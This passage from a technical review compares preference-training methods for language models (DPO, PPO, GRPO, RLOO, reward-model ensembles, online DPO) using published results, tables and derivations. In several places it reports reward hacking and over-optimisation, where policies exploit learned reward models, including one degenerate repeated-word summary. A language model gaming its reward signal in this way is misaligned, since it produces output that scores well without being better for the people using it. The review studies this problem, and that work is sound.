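The log-ratio gives every response a score, so researchers can test it like any other reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with explicit reward models built on the same language models, which had 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on one preference dataset, then measured how often each picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from that dataset and in pairs from other datasets.

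On data similar to the training data, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in 95%. Across 35 experiments with such shifts in the data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

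This gap alone is weak evidence about the quality of DPO's text, since accuracy and win rate were nearly unrelated in the Pythia experiments. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured the effect on a policy. They gave a 2-billion-parameter DPO-trained model two more rounds of DPO on newly sampled responses, labelled by an explicit reward model in one run and by the implicit reward in the other. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Training an explicit reward model to label new responses was therefore worthwhile, at least for this one small model.

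### Training the policy to match several reward models

Fisch and colleagues use explicit reward models without generating new text. Their method, e-DPO, is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another. The developer first trains the reward models and uses them to score both responses in every training pair. This happens once, before policy training begins. The policy then learns to make the gap between its own implicit rewards equal to the gap between a reward model's scores, by lowering the loss

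$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio, as before.

Suppose the reward model scores the first response 0.5 points above the second and $\beta = 0.1$. The two log-ratios should then differ by 5, for example +3 and −2. At that gap the distillation loss is zero, and widening the gap would raise it. The ordinary DPO loss at the same point is 0.47, and training would continue to widen the gap.

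This loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so both could still fall together. To prevent that, e-DPO adds a second term, $\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from RLHF's penalty, and it becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model often writes.

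With an ensemble, e-DPO calculates the distillation loss for every reward model and uses the smallest one for each batch. Each update therefore trains the policy to match the reward model it already fits best on that batch. Adding a constant to one reward model's scores doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. The spread of the scores matters because doubling a reward model's scores would double the gap that the policy has to match.

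Fisch and colleagues justify this rule with a theorem stating that the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference model is whichever member's optimal policy stays closest to the reference model. However, the proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which generally requires the set of reward models to include every weighted average of its members. Suppose the reference model finds responses A and B equally likely, one member scores A higher, and the other scores B higher by the same amount. The policy with the best worst-case improvement keeps A and B equally likely, but neither member's optimal policy does. So e-DPO can choose a sensible member of the ensemble, but it does not necessarily hedge between members that disagree.

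In the main experiment, choosing the right ensemble member mattered most. Fisch and colleagues had a reward model relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained each of the five ensemble members on a different selection of pairs to give it a different length bias. The reward model that relabelled the pairs generally favoured longer summaries, and it also judged the finished policies.

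When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and e-DPO was generally the best. The ensemble member that the policy matched best often had the opposite bias to the policy's training data. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. The ensemble therefore helped against a bias that its designers knew about and had varied on purpose. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain.

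On dialogue data without an added bias, e-DPO's benefit was small. With a Gemini model as judge, e-DPO beat the supervised model on 65.8% of prompts, compared with 65.6% for distillation from a single reward model and 64.2% for plain DPO. In a direct comparison with DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% of the time, lost 46.9%, and tied the rest.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) provide a second test of e-DPO in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, though as developers of a competing method. Their three reward models differed only in the starting values of the scoring layer. When GPT-4o compared summaries of news articles with human-written ones, the human summaries won 58.5% of comparisons against DPO and 54.4% against e-DPO, an advantage of about four points for e-DPO. e-DPO had no advantage on AlpacaEval, where the competing method beat DPO on 61.6% of prompts and e-DPO on 62.0%.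 The three reward models were probably much more alike than Fisch and colleagues' five, which may explain why the ensemble did not help on AlpacaEval.

Most of the extra computation goes into training the reward models. Fisch and colleagues trained each one for 3,000 steps of 64 examples, and the policy for 10,000 steps of 16, all starting from the same language model. Five reward models therefore processed 960,000 training examples, compared with 160,000 for the policy. By this count, e-DPO needed about seven times as much training as plain DPO, while distilling one reward model needed about 2.2 times as much. Scoring the pairs adds little computation, since it requires no text generation and can run in parallel. Smaller or already published reward models would reduce the computation. Nath and colleagues call the overhead of e-DPO's ensembles significant. Their own method trains only one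 reward model, so e-DPO with three members requires three times as much reward-model training.

For a developer with little compute, a gain of one or two points on ordinary data hardly justifies the full ensemble. Distilling a single reward model gives much of the benefit. An ensemble is worth considering mainly when the developer suspects a particular bias in the preference data and can train reward models that differ in that bias.

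### Penalising uncertain responses

Ensembles can also help identify which preference pairs should have less weight in DPO. DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking, so mislabelled pairs often get a high weight. If the policy correctly gives one response an implicit reward 3 higher than the other's, the pair has a weight of 0.05 in the next update, but flipping its label raises the weight to 0.95. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore use an ensemble's disagreement about each response, $u$, to change the DPO loss.

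One version subtracts the uncertainty $u$ from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then adds $u(y_w) - u(y_l)$ to the margin inside the loss. If the margin is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, the margin rises to 0.9 and the pair's weight falls from 0.38 to 0.29. But if both responses are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel and the penalty has no effect.

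To avoid this, the other version multiplies the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the DPO loss, this multiplies each response's log-ratio by $e^{u/\tau}$, which has the same effect as using a larger $\beta$ for uncertain responses. The policy then reaches a given margin with a smaller change in probability.

The multiplied version does not always make the policy more cautious during training, because the factor also multiplies the update. Suppose the factor is 1.3 for both responses in a pair. If the policy already ranks them in the labelled order with a margin of 2, the update is about 25% smaller than in plain DPO. If it ranks them the other way by a margin of 1, the update is about 40% larger. A mislabelled pair can therefore have more influence than in plain DPO, although the method is meant to reduce that influence.

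Houliston and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), using human preferences about an assistant's replies. The uncertainty estimates came from five reward models, each trained on 90% of the preference pairs. The same five models scored the policies' replies to 500 test prompts. The table gives average scores with the penalty at its middle strength. The last column covers the 50 test prompts whose original responses had the highest ensemble uncertainty.

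| Source of the replies | All prompts | Most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Plain DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| DPO with uncertainty subtracted | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| DPO with uncertainty multiplied | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 0.31 | −0.35 |

With standard errors of about 0.01, the multiplied version clearly scored higher than plain DPO, while subtraction made little difference. But the same ensemble guided training and scored the results, so a policy that learned to score well on these five models would look better whether or not people preferred it. The reward models scored the preferred reply higher only 67% of the time. For the most uncertain prompts, they also scored the dataset's chosen responses below the replies of every policy in the table, which casts further doubt on the last column. Plain DPO was also a weak baseline, since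 it had barely improved on the supervised model.

The reward models together needed four and a half passes through the preference data, in addition to DPO's single pass. Houliston and colleagues' results don't show that this extra computation is worthwhile for open-ended text, because no independent judge compared the replies.

### An ensemble used after DPO

A developer can also train a policy with DPO and then continue with reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pessimism's Paradox* with a 14-billion-parameter policy and three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They concluded that a larger $\beta$ during DPO, which should keep the policy closer to the reference model, leads to more reward hacking later.

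The evidence for this is weak. They tested only three values of $\beta$, and the task was school mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They defined hacking as a positive gap between the ensemble's score and true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, but describe the measured gap as negative throughout. Their damage measure counts only positive gaps, so it should have been zero, yet they report values from 31 to 146. They also made the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage depend on the same $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their DPO training.

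## Direct comparisons of RLHF and DPO on text quality

RLHF and DPO can both over-optimise, and published comparisons disagree about which gives better text after reasonable tuning. DPO did better than PPO in the first experiments, in 2023, but reinforcement learning did better in several experiments in 2024. Later results depend on the version of each method, and the gaps are often small on open-ended writing. Almost all of these studies used RLHF with a single reward model.

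### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to write a positive continuation of a film review's opening. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence. DPO achieved more than PPO throughout, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. A perfect optimiser trained on those scores would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO was clearly optimising badly.

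The second task was summarising Reddit posts. The policy was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the preference data were human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two models' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

GPT-4's preference in that direct comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when judging which one better covered the important points, and 54% when also judging concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it matched human judgments more closely, but changing the prompt moved the result by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO's 61% and PPO's 57%.

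They also had the same two policies summarize news articles, which neither had been trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). The team had no PPO model of its own for this task and could not get better answers from a published one than from the base Pythia model. It therefore used the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. This result is weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO policy.

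### Simpler and better-tuned reinforcement learning

RLHF can use reinforcement learning algorithms other than PPO. *Back to Basics* (2024) compares PPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that treats the whole response as a single action and needs neither a value model nor clipping. One variant, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last is 2, the average of the other three, so its advantage is 4.

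The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with the reference summaries or the preferred replies in the data:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

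DPO easily beat PPO on dialogue, but RLOO beat DPO in every column, by 0.3 to 11.3 points. PPO's dialogue result with Llama looks like a failed run, since its replies averaged only 16 tokens, against 61 for RLOO with four samples and 104 for DPO. The win rates do not control for length, so DPO's longer replies may also have helped it.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got much better results from PPO on the same dialogue data in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Llama 2 7B with both methods and had GPT-4 compare the replies. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of the time, the same share that DPO had won with Rafailov and colleagues' human raters. PPO's lead was smaller, at 36% to 28%, against an iterative version of DPO that trains on new responses labelled by a reward model.

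Xu and colleagues credit PPO's best results to three changes: normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it frozen. These changes mattered a great deal for programming. On introductory problems, PPO without them cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while PPO with all three raised it to 44.4%. The changes made little difference in dialogue. A reward model kept out of training gave the supervised model's replies an average score of 0.532, DPO's 0.611, iterative DPO's 0.678 and plain PPO's 0.706. Adding the three changes raised PPO's score only to 0.718.

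DPO was also more sensitive than PPO to its starting model. In a test on safety data, a DPO policy that started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO raised this to 72%. PPO reached 99.5% without that step.

Xu and colleagues also conclude from the safety data that PPO's answers are more helpful than DPO's, but this result depends on which DPO model they compare. The DPO model trained without pairs in which both responses were unsafe had a helpfulness score of +2.46 and a safety rate of 81%. The one trained without pairs in which both were safe had −2.86 and 96%. Their final comparison uses the second model, against a PPO policy with +1.69 and 99.5%. DPO could match PPO's helpfulness or come close to its safety, but no single DPO model did both.

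They gave a theoretical explanation close to that of Song and colleagues. They proved that any policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise this loss, such as those that favour responses the reference model never gives.

### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods more broadly, training the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, with each of them on five preference datasets. DPO and the reward model for PPO learned from exactly the same pairs, at most about 61,000 per dataset. The team then tested the policies on 11 benchmarks. Each cell gives DPO's score followed by PPO's:

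| Preference data | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 46.7, 47.4 | 56.2, 54.2 | 56.7, 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.8, 49.7 | 58.5, 55.8 | 54.7, 55.9 |
| HH | 46.6, 47.0 | 60.0, 58.0 | 57.8, 57.9 |
| Nectar | 48.4, 47.4 | 68.1, 60.1 | 58.4, 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8, 54.4 | 69.3, 71.5 | 61.0, 62.2 |
| Average lead of PPO | +0.1 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

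PPO had the higher overall average on every dataset, but its lead came from coding, safety and reasoning. On instruction following, the category closest to open-ended writing, the two methods were level. The choice of dataset mattered far more there than the choice of method, since DPO's score varied by six points across datasets. PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness, largely because of the Nectar data, where it trailed by eight points.

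The instruction-following score combines two kinds of test. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges chat answers, and in IFEval, a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a required length. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but did no better on the combined score, so it must have done worse on IFEval. Longer PPO training raised AlpacaEval scores and lowered IFEval scores. PPO may have written better chat answers, or it may have learned to write answers that model judges score highly. Ivison and colleagues did not ask people to rate the answers.

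In a later run with Llama 3 8B and the UltraFeedback data, PPO led DPO by a much larger margin on instruction following, 56.0 to 50.4. In the other five comparisons, the two methods scored within two points of each other in this category.

### What a better reward model adds

Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model, which gives some idea of how much a better reward signal can improve open-ended text. They used two model sizes and two sets of preference data, UltraFeedback alone and a mixture of several datasets. The second column gives the rise in average benchmark score when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the supervised model. The last two columns give results after PPO.

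| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixed data | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixed data | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

When trained only on UltraFeedback, the larger reward model was much better at picking responses, but using it in PPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.6 points, compared with five points on mathematics. When trained on mixed data, the larger model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6. A stronger reward model can therefore improve open-ended answers, but in this experiment that required both a larger model and more varied data.

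An ensemble of five 13-billion-parameter reward models would have 65 billion parameters in total, so it would need about as much memory as the 70-billion-parameter model. If its members were all trained on the same dataset, the ensemble would have to improve on a single 13-billion-parameter model in some way that the larger model did not. It might do this by allowing longer or less restrained training. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback worked well with a weaker KL penalty, which is also the main benefit that Coste and colleagues found for ensembles. Ivison and colleagues say that the 13-billion-parameter reward model does almost as well for developers with limited compute.

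### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Most of these studies tuned some methods more than others. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave each of 17 algorithms the same compute budget for tuning. They tried three learning rates, three KL penalties and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. In all they ran more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each algorithm's best policy with the supervised model on 200 prompts:

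| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Best-of-n cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several responses. The paper lists the first five methods as the top performers, but IPO scored 8 points below PPO on dialogue, and best-of-n cloning scored 1 point below. GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and DPO beat PPO on both tasks by 9 to 17 points.

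This is good evidence that PPO is a poor representative of RLHF, at least for small models. The evidence about ordinary DPO is weaker, because Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collected new preferences during training. It probably differed from standard DPO in other ways too. Its best $\beta$ for summaries was zero, but in the standard loss $\beta$ multiplies the whole margin, so at zero the loss would be constant and the policy would learn nothing.

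The judge was also only about 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons, and the measured gap between two methods would be about 40% of the true one. But a judge from the same family as the reward model may share some of its preferences, and its errors would then favour whichever method exploited those preferences most. Some policies had certainly exploited the reward model, since one summary in the paper's appendix is a fragment of a word repeated over and over.

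The ranking may also not hold for larger models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that the algorithms ranked differently in models with 3 billion parameters than in models with 7 billion.

### Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO policies throughout training on the HH dialogue data, as they move away from the reference model. At low KL divergence, DPO had the higher win rate. Its win rate then peaked and fell, although the policy kept getting better at ranking held-out preference pairs. GRPO's reward and win rate both rose until the end of the experiment.

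This could explain some of the earlier disagreement, because two studies of the same methods can have opposite results if training stops at different distances from the reference model. But GRPO will not always keep improving. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, RLHF with a single reward model peaked slightly higher than DPO and then collapsed.

Neither curve shows how much better a policy could have been at the same distance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that limit. Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularised objective, a response's log-ratio is $r/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging the log-ratio over the responses of $\pi^*$, then over those of the reference model, and subtracting the second average from the first gives

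$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

No policy gains more reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good response (reward 1) half the time and a bad one (reward 0) the other half. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives the good response 88% of the time. This raises the average reward by 0.38 at a KL divergence of 0.33, and no other policy at that divergence raises it more.

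Real prompts have too many possible responses to list, but one can estimate both quantities by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues took 10,000 samples per prompt and repeated the calculation for many values of $\beta$ to trace the whole curve before any training. They did this for Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and for safe answers with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. They then tuned PPO, GRPO and DPO extensively and plotted the best run of each against the limit.

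All three methods fell well below the limit at every KL divergence tested, while best-of-n came close to it. The trained policies therefore fell short because of poor optimisation, since the reference model can already produce responses with higher scores. But at the highest KL divergence, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses for every request, which takes too much computation for ordinary use.

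The vertical axis in this comparison is the score from a learned reward model, which does not directly measure text quality. This metric also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because PPO and GRPO were trained on that reward model's scores, while DPO was trained only on the preference pairs and was not pushed to match the reward model where it disagreed with them. Best-of-n exploits the reward model, including its mistakes, almost as fully as possible.

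### Creative writing and long answers

Summaries and short chat replies make up most of this evidence. Creative writing gets less attention, and the few results do not clearly favour either method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives separate scores for writing and role-play, with higher scores being better:

| Training | SmolLM 3B, writing | SmolLM 3B, role-play | Llama 3.2 3B, writing | Llama 3.2 3B, role-play |
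|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.95 | 6.70 | 6.40 |
| DPO | 2.90 | 3.75 | 6.30 | 6.05 |
| PPO | 3.70 | 3.85 | 6.30 | 5.85 |
| GRPO | 3.65 | 3.65 | 6.30 | 5.95 |

With SmolLM, DPO scored lower than PPO and GRPO. With Llama, it tied with them on writing and scored slightly higher on role-play. None of the three methods improved on either starting model in writing or role-play. The same training raised some mathematics and reasoning scores, so the runs had not simply failed. Preference training with any of these three methods can evidently make a small model worse at creative writing. KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, raised the writing scores of both models, to 4.55 and 6.80.

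*OpenGenAlign* (2025) shows that PPO can greatly improve long answers when the reward model suits the task. The researchers built a preference dataset for open-ended writing based on long source texts, trained a reward model on it, and then used PPO on several policies. Both the reward model and OpenAI's o3 compared the results with each policy's earlier output. After PPO, Llama 3.2 3B won 91% of comparisons on prompts from the review site Yelp and a little over 70% on WebGLM, another of the three tasks.

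Policies trained with this reward model had win rates about ten points higher than those trained with a baseline. This gain is larger than the difference between PPO and DPO on open-ended text in most of the studies above, which suggests that developers of long-form writing models should first look for suitable preference data. The researchers did not train a DPO model on the same pairs, and DPO might have gained from them too.

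### Diversity

Win rates don't measure how varied a model's answers are, which matters when someone asks for ten story ideas. RLHF tends to make answers less varied. In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), researchers sampled 16 answers to each opening question of MT-Bench and 16 to each follow-up. RLHF reduced diversity in most of the settings they tried.

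In theory, DPO should reduce the diversity of outputs as much as RLHF does, because both methods have the same optimal policy at a given $\beta$. In practice, they approach that optimum differently, and direct measurements are hard to interpret. *Back to Basics* reports that the share of distinct words in the Llama models' dialogue replies was 0.34 for PPO and 0.08 for DPO. But longer texts repeat common words more often. Across all eight methods tested, the share never rises as average reply length increases, so the measure may reflect little besides length.

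Developers can get more varied text from any model by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment, PPO's win rate fell to that of the base GPT-J model at high temperatures, while DPO's held up much better. People preferred PPO's summaries at a temperature of 1 to its summaries at 0 only 17% of the time. DPO lost less quality than PPO as the temperature rose in this experiment, although the PPO policy was also less well trained.

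*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds a diversity reward to reinforcement learning. At both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the resulting models beat ordinary GRPO on quality and diversity across a range of temperatures. RLHF therefore does not have to narrow a model's output. Online training makes such a reward easy to add because the policy already writes several responses to each prompt, which the developer can compare with one another.

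The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may also matter for fiction. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested PPO and GRPO versions of an existing diversity method on short stories, and PPO gave better results overall.

### Ensemble RLHF against DPO

Ono and colleagues' small summarisation experiment appears to be the only published test of ensemble RLHF against DPO on the same data. DPO won by a wide margin. Other ensemble studies leave DPO out. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), for instance, includes an ensemble of three reward models and another of five adapters, but its other baselines are all forms of PPO.

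The same is true of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used simulated preferences and a policy with 7 billion parameters, larger than in most ensemble tests. The researchers report that over-optimisation remained a problem with four-member ensembles, whether they used the minimum score or a variance penalty. A reward model predicted the gold model's choice 76% of the time on responses made up only of tokens that were plausible given the preference data, but only 58% of the time on responses with at least one implausible token. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on, and the researchers argue that all members of an ensemble may overrate them together.

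There is little direct evidence on how reward-model ensembles compare with DPO, and an indirect estimate depends heavily on which comparison of PPO and DPO it uses. In one of Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the ensemble beat a single reward model on about 58% of prompts, or odds of 1.38 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one can combine win rates by multiplying their odds. If PPO also beats DPO 58% of the time, as Xu and colleagues found when ties are left out, the ensemble's odds against DPO would be $1.38 \times 1.38 = 1.9$, a win rate of 66%. If DPO instead beats PPO 58% of the time, as Rafailov and colleagues' human raters judged, the two effects would cancel, giving a win rate of 50%.

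Even that range is too precise, because the three figures behind it come from different judges. Coste and colleagues used the gold reward model that had labelled the training data, while the other two figures come from GPT-4 and from people. Comparing AlpacaEval results does not solve the problem, because the studies used different versions. Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles on AlpacaEval against answers from a GPT-3 model, while Ivison and colleagues' 3.4-point lead for PPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a stronger baseline model and corrects for length.

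The single-reward-model policy that links ensemble results to DPO results also differs between studies. Ensembles help most when a single reward model would have led to heavy over-optimisation. Researchers who compare PPO with DPO tune PPO and pick a good run, which already avoids much of that over-optimisation. Adding the ensemble's full advantage to a well-tuned PPO policy would therefore count part of the same improvement twice.

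If RLHF with one reward model beats DPO on a developer's own task, and an ensemble improves the text according to the same judge, then ensemble RLHF should beat DPO there too. The published results do not show how large the advantage would be. The ensemble may also fail to improve the text. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation tests, every policy was worse with the ensemble than with a single reward model.

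## Whether the difference comes from the algorithm or from fresh samples

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss and in where their training responses come from, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To separate the two, researchers have kept the DPO loss and replaced the fixed preference pairs with pairs sampled during training. In most of these experiments, using fresh responses made more difference than the choice of loss.

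### How online DPO works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a repeating cycle. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, then writes responses to the next batch. A language model or a person can also label the pairs.

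Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Online DPO trains on the responses that scored 6 and 1 and discards the other two. Raising the top score to 60 would not change the update, because the loss depends only on which response is preferred. GRPO would train on all four, and its update would depend on the sizes of the scores.

The developer does not have to generate new responses after every training step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate responses with a copy of the policy, which they update to match the policy every $s$ steps. Training is fully online at $s=1$, semi-online at larger values, and offline if the copy never changes. Iterative DPO has very long intervals, because the policy trains on a whole dataset before generating a new one. Longer intervals make generation easier to run in parallel.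 With 32 prompts per step and $s=10$, the copy can answer 320 prompts at once.

### The DPO loss with fixed and fresh responses

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, compared three methods that each started with 50,000 preference pairs. Standard DPO trained on the pairs themselves. The other two methods used a fixed reward model, trained on preference pairs, to score new responses from the policy. One then applied the DPO loss and the other used PPO. The tasks had rewards that a computer could calculate exactly, such as the number of different nouns in a short text. The table gives the final rewards, and higher is better on every task:

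| Task | DPO, fixed pairs | DPO loss, fresh responses | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 33.2 | 24.9 |
| Use words from a hidden list | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Write text that a large model finds likelier than a small one does | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Work through arithmetic correctly | −17.1 | −3.5 | −13.2 |

The DPO loss did better with fresh responses than with fixed pairs on all four tasks. It also beat PPO on all four, so PPO's loss gave no advantage here. However, the policies had only 125 million parameters (1.3 billion for arithmetic), and none of the rewards measured writing quality.

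Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment was less one-sided. Iterative DPO came closer to PPO than offline DPO did, but GPT-4 still preferred PPO's replies.

### Results on open-ended prompts

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the full range from offline to online training on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 of these prompts and scored the responses for every method with Athene, a published 8-billion-parameter reward model. For offline DPO, Athene labeled responses that the starting model had generated before training. Offline and online DPO therefore had the same loss and the same source of labels, but differed in how recent the responses were.

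The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, each with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
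| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Changing from offline to online DPO added 12 to 30 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by only 4 to 8 points, with DPO ahead in three of the four columns. Semi-online DPO was usually close to fully online DPO, so a developer can refresh the responses every five or ten steps and lose little.

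Longer intervals made training too unstable on these prompts. At $s=100$, the policy would have gone through the 1,000 prompts about three times before getting new responses. On mathematics, where a program checked the answers and the team had far more prompts, $s=100$ worked as well as full online training. Math500 accuracy was 58.9% with $s=100$, 58.7% with online DPO, 58.1% with GRPO and 53.7% with offline DPO.

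Some of the gain on open-ended prompts may come from exploiting the Athene reward model, which gives long answers higher scores. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. The team selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length, but neither removes every bias that a reward model may share with the judges.

Online training on chat prompts alone also damaged other abilities, lowering accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3% and gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 65.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 62.8% from chat alone. The combined run used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, so the higher win rate may not come from adding mathematics.

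### Why fresh responses help

It is puzzling that fresh responses help when the reward model that labels them learned only from the original pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, in a simulation with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and mostly 770-million-parameter policies. The offline policies trained on pairs that the gold model labelled. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new responses.

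On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised. Better tuning of online training can't explain the result, since the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

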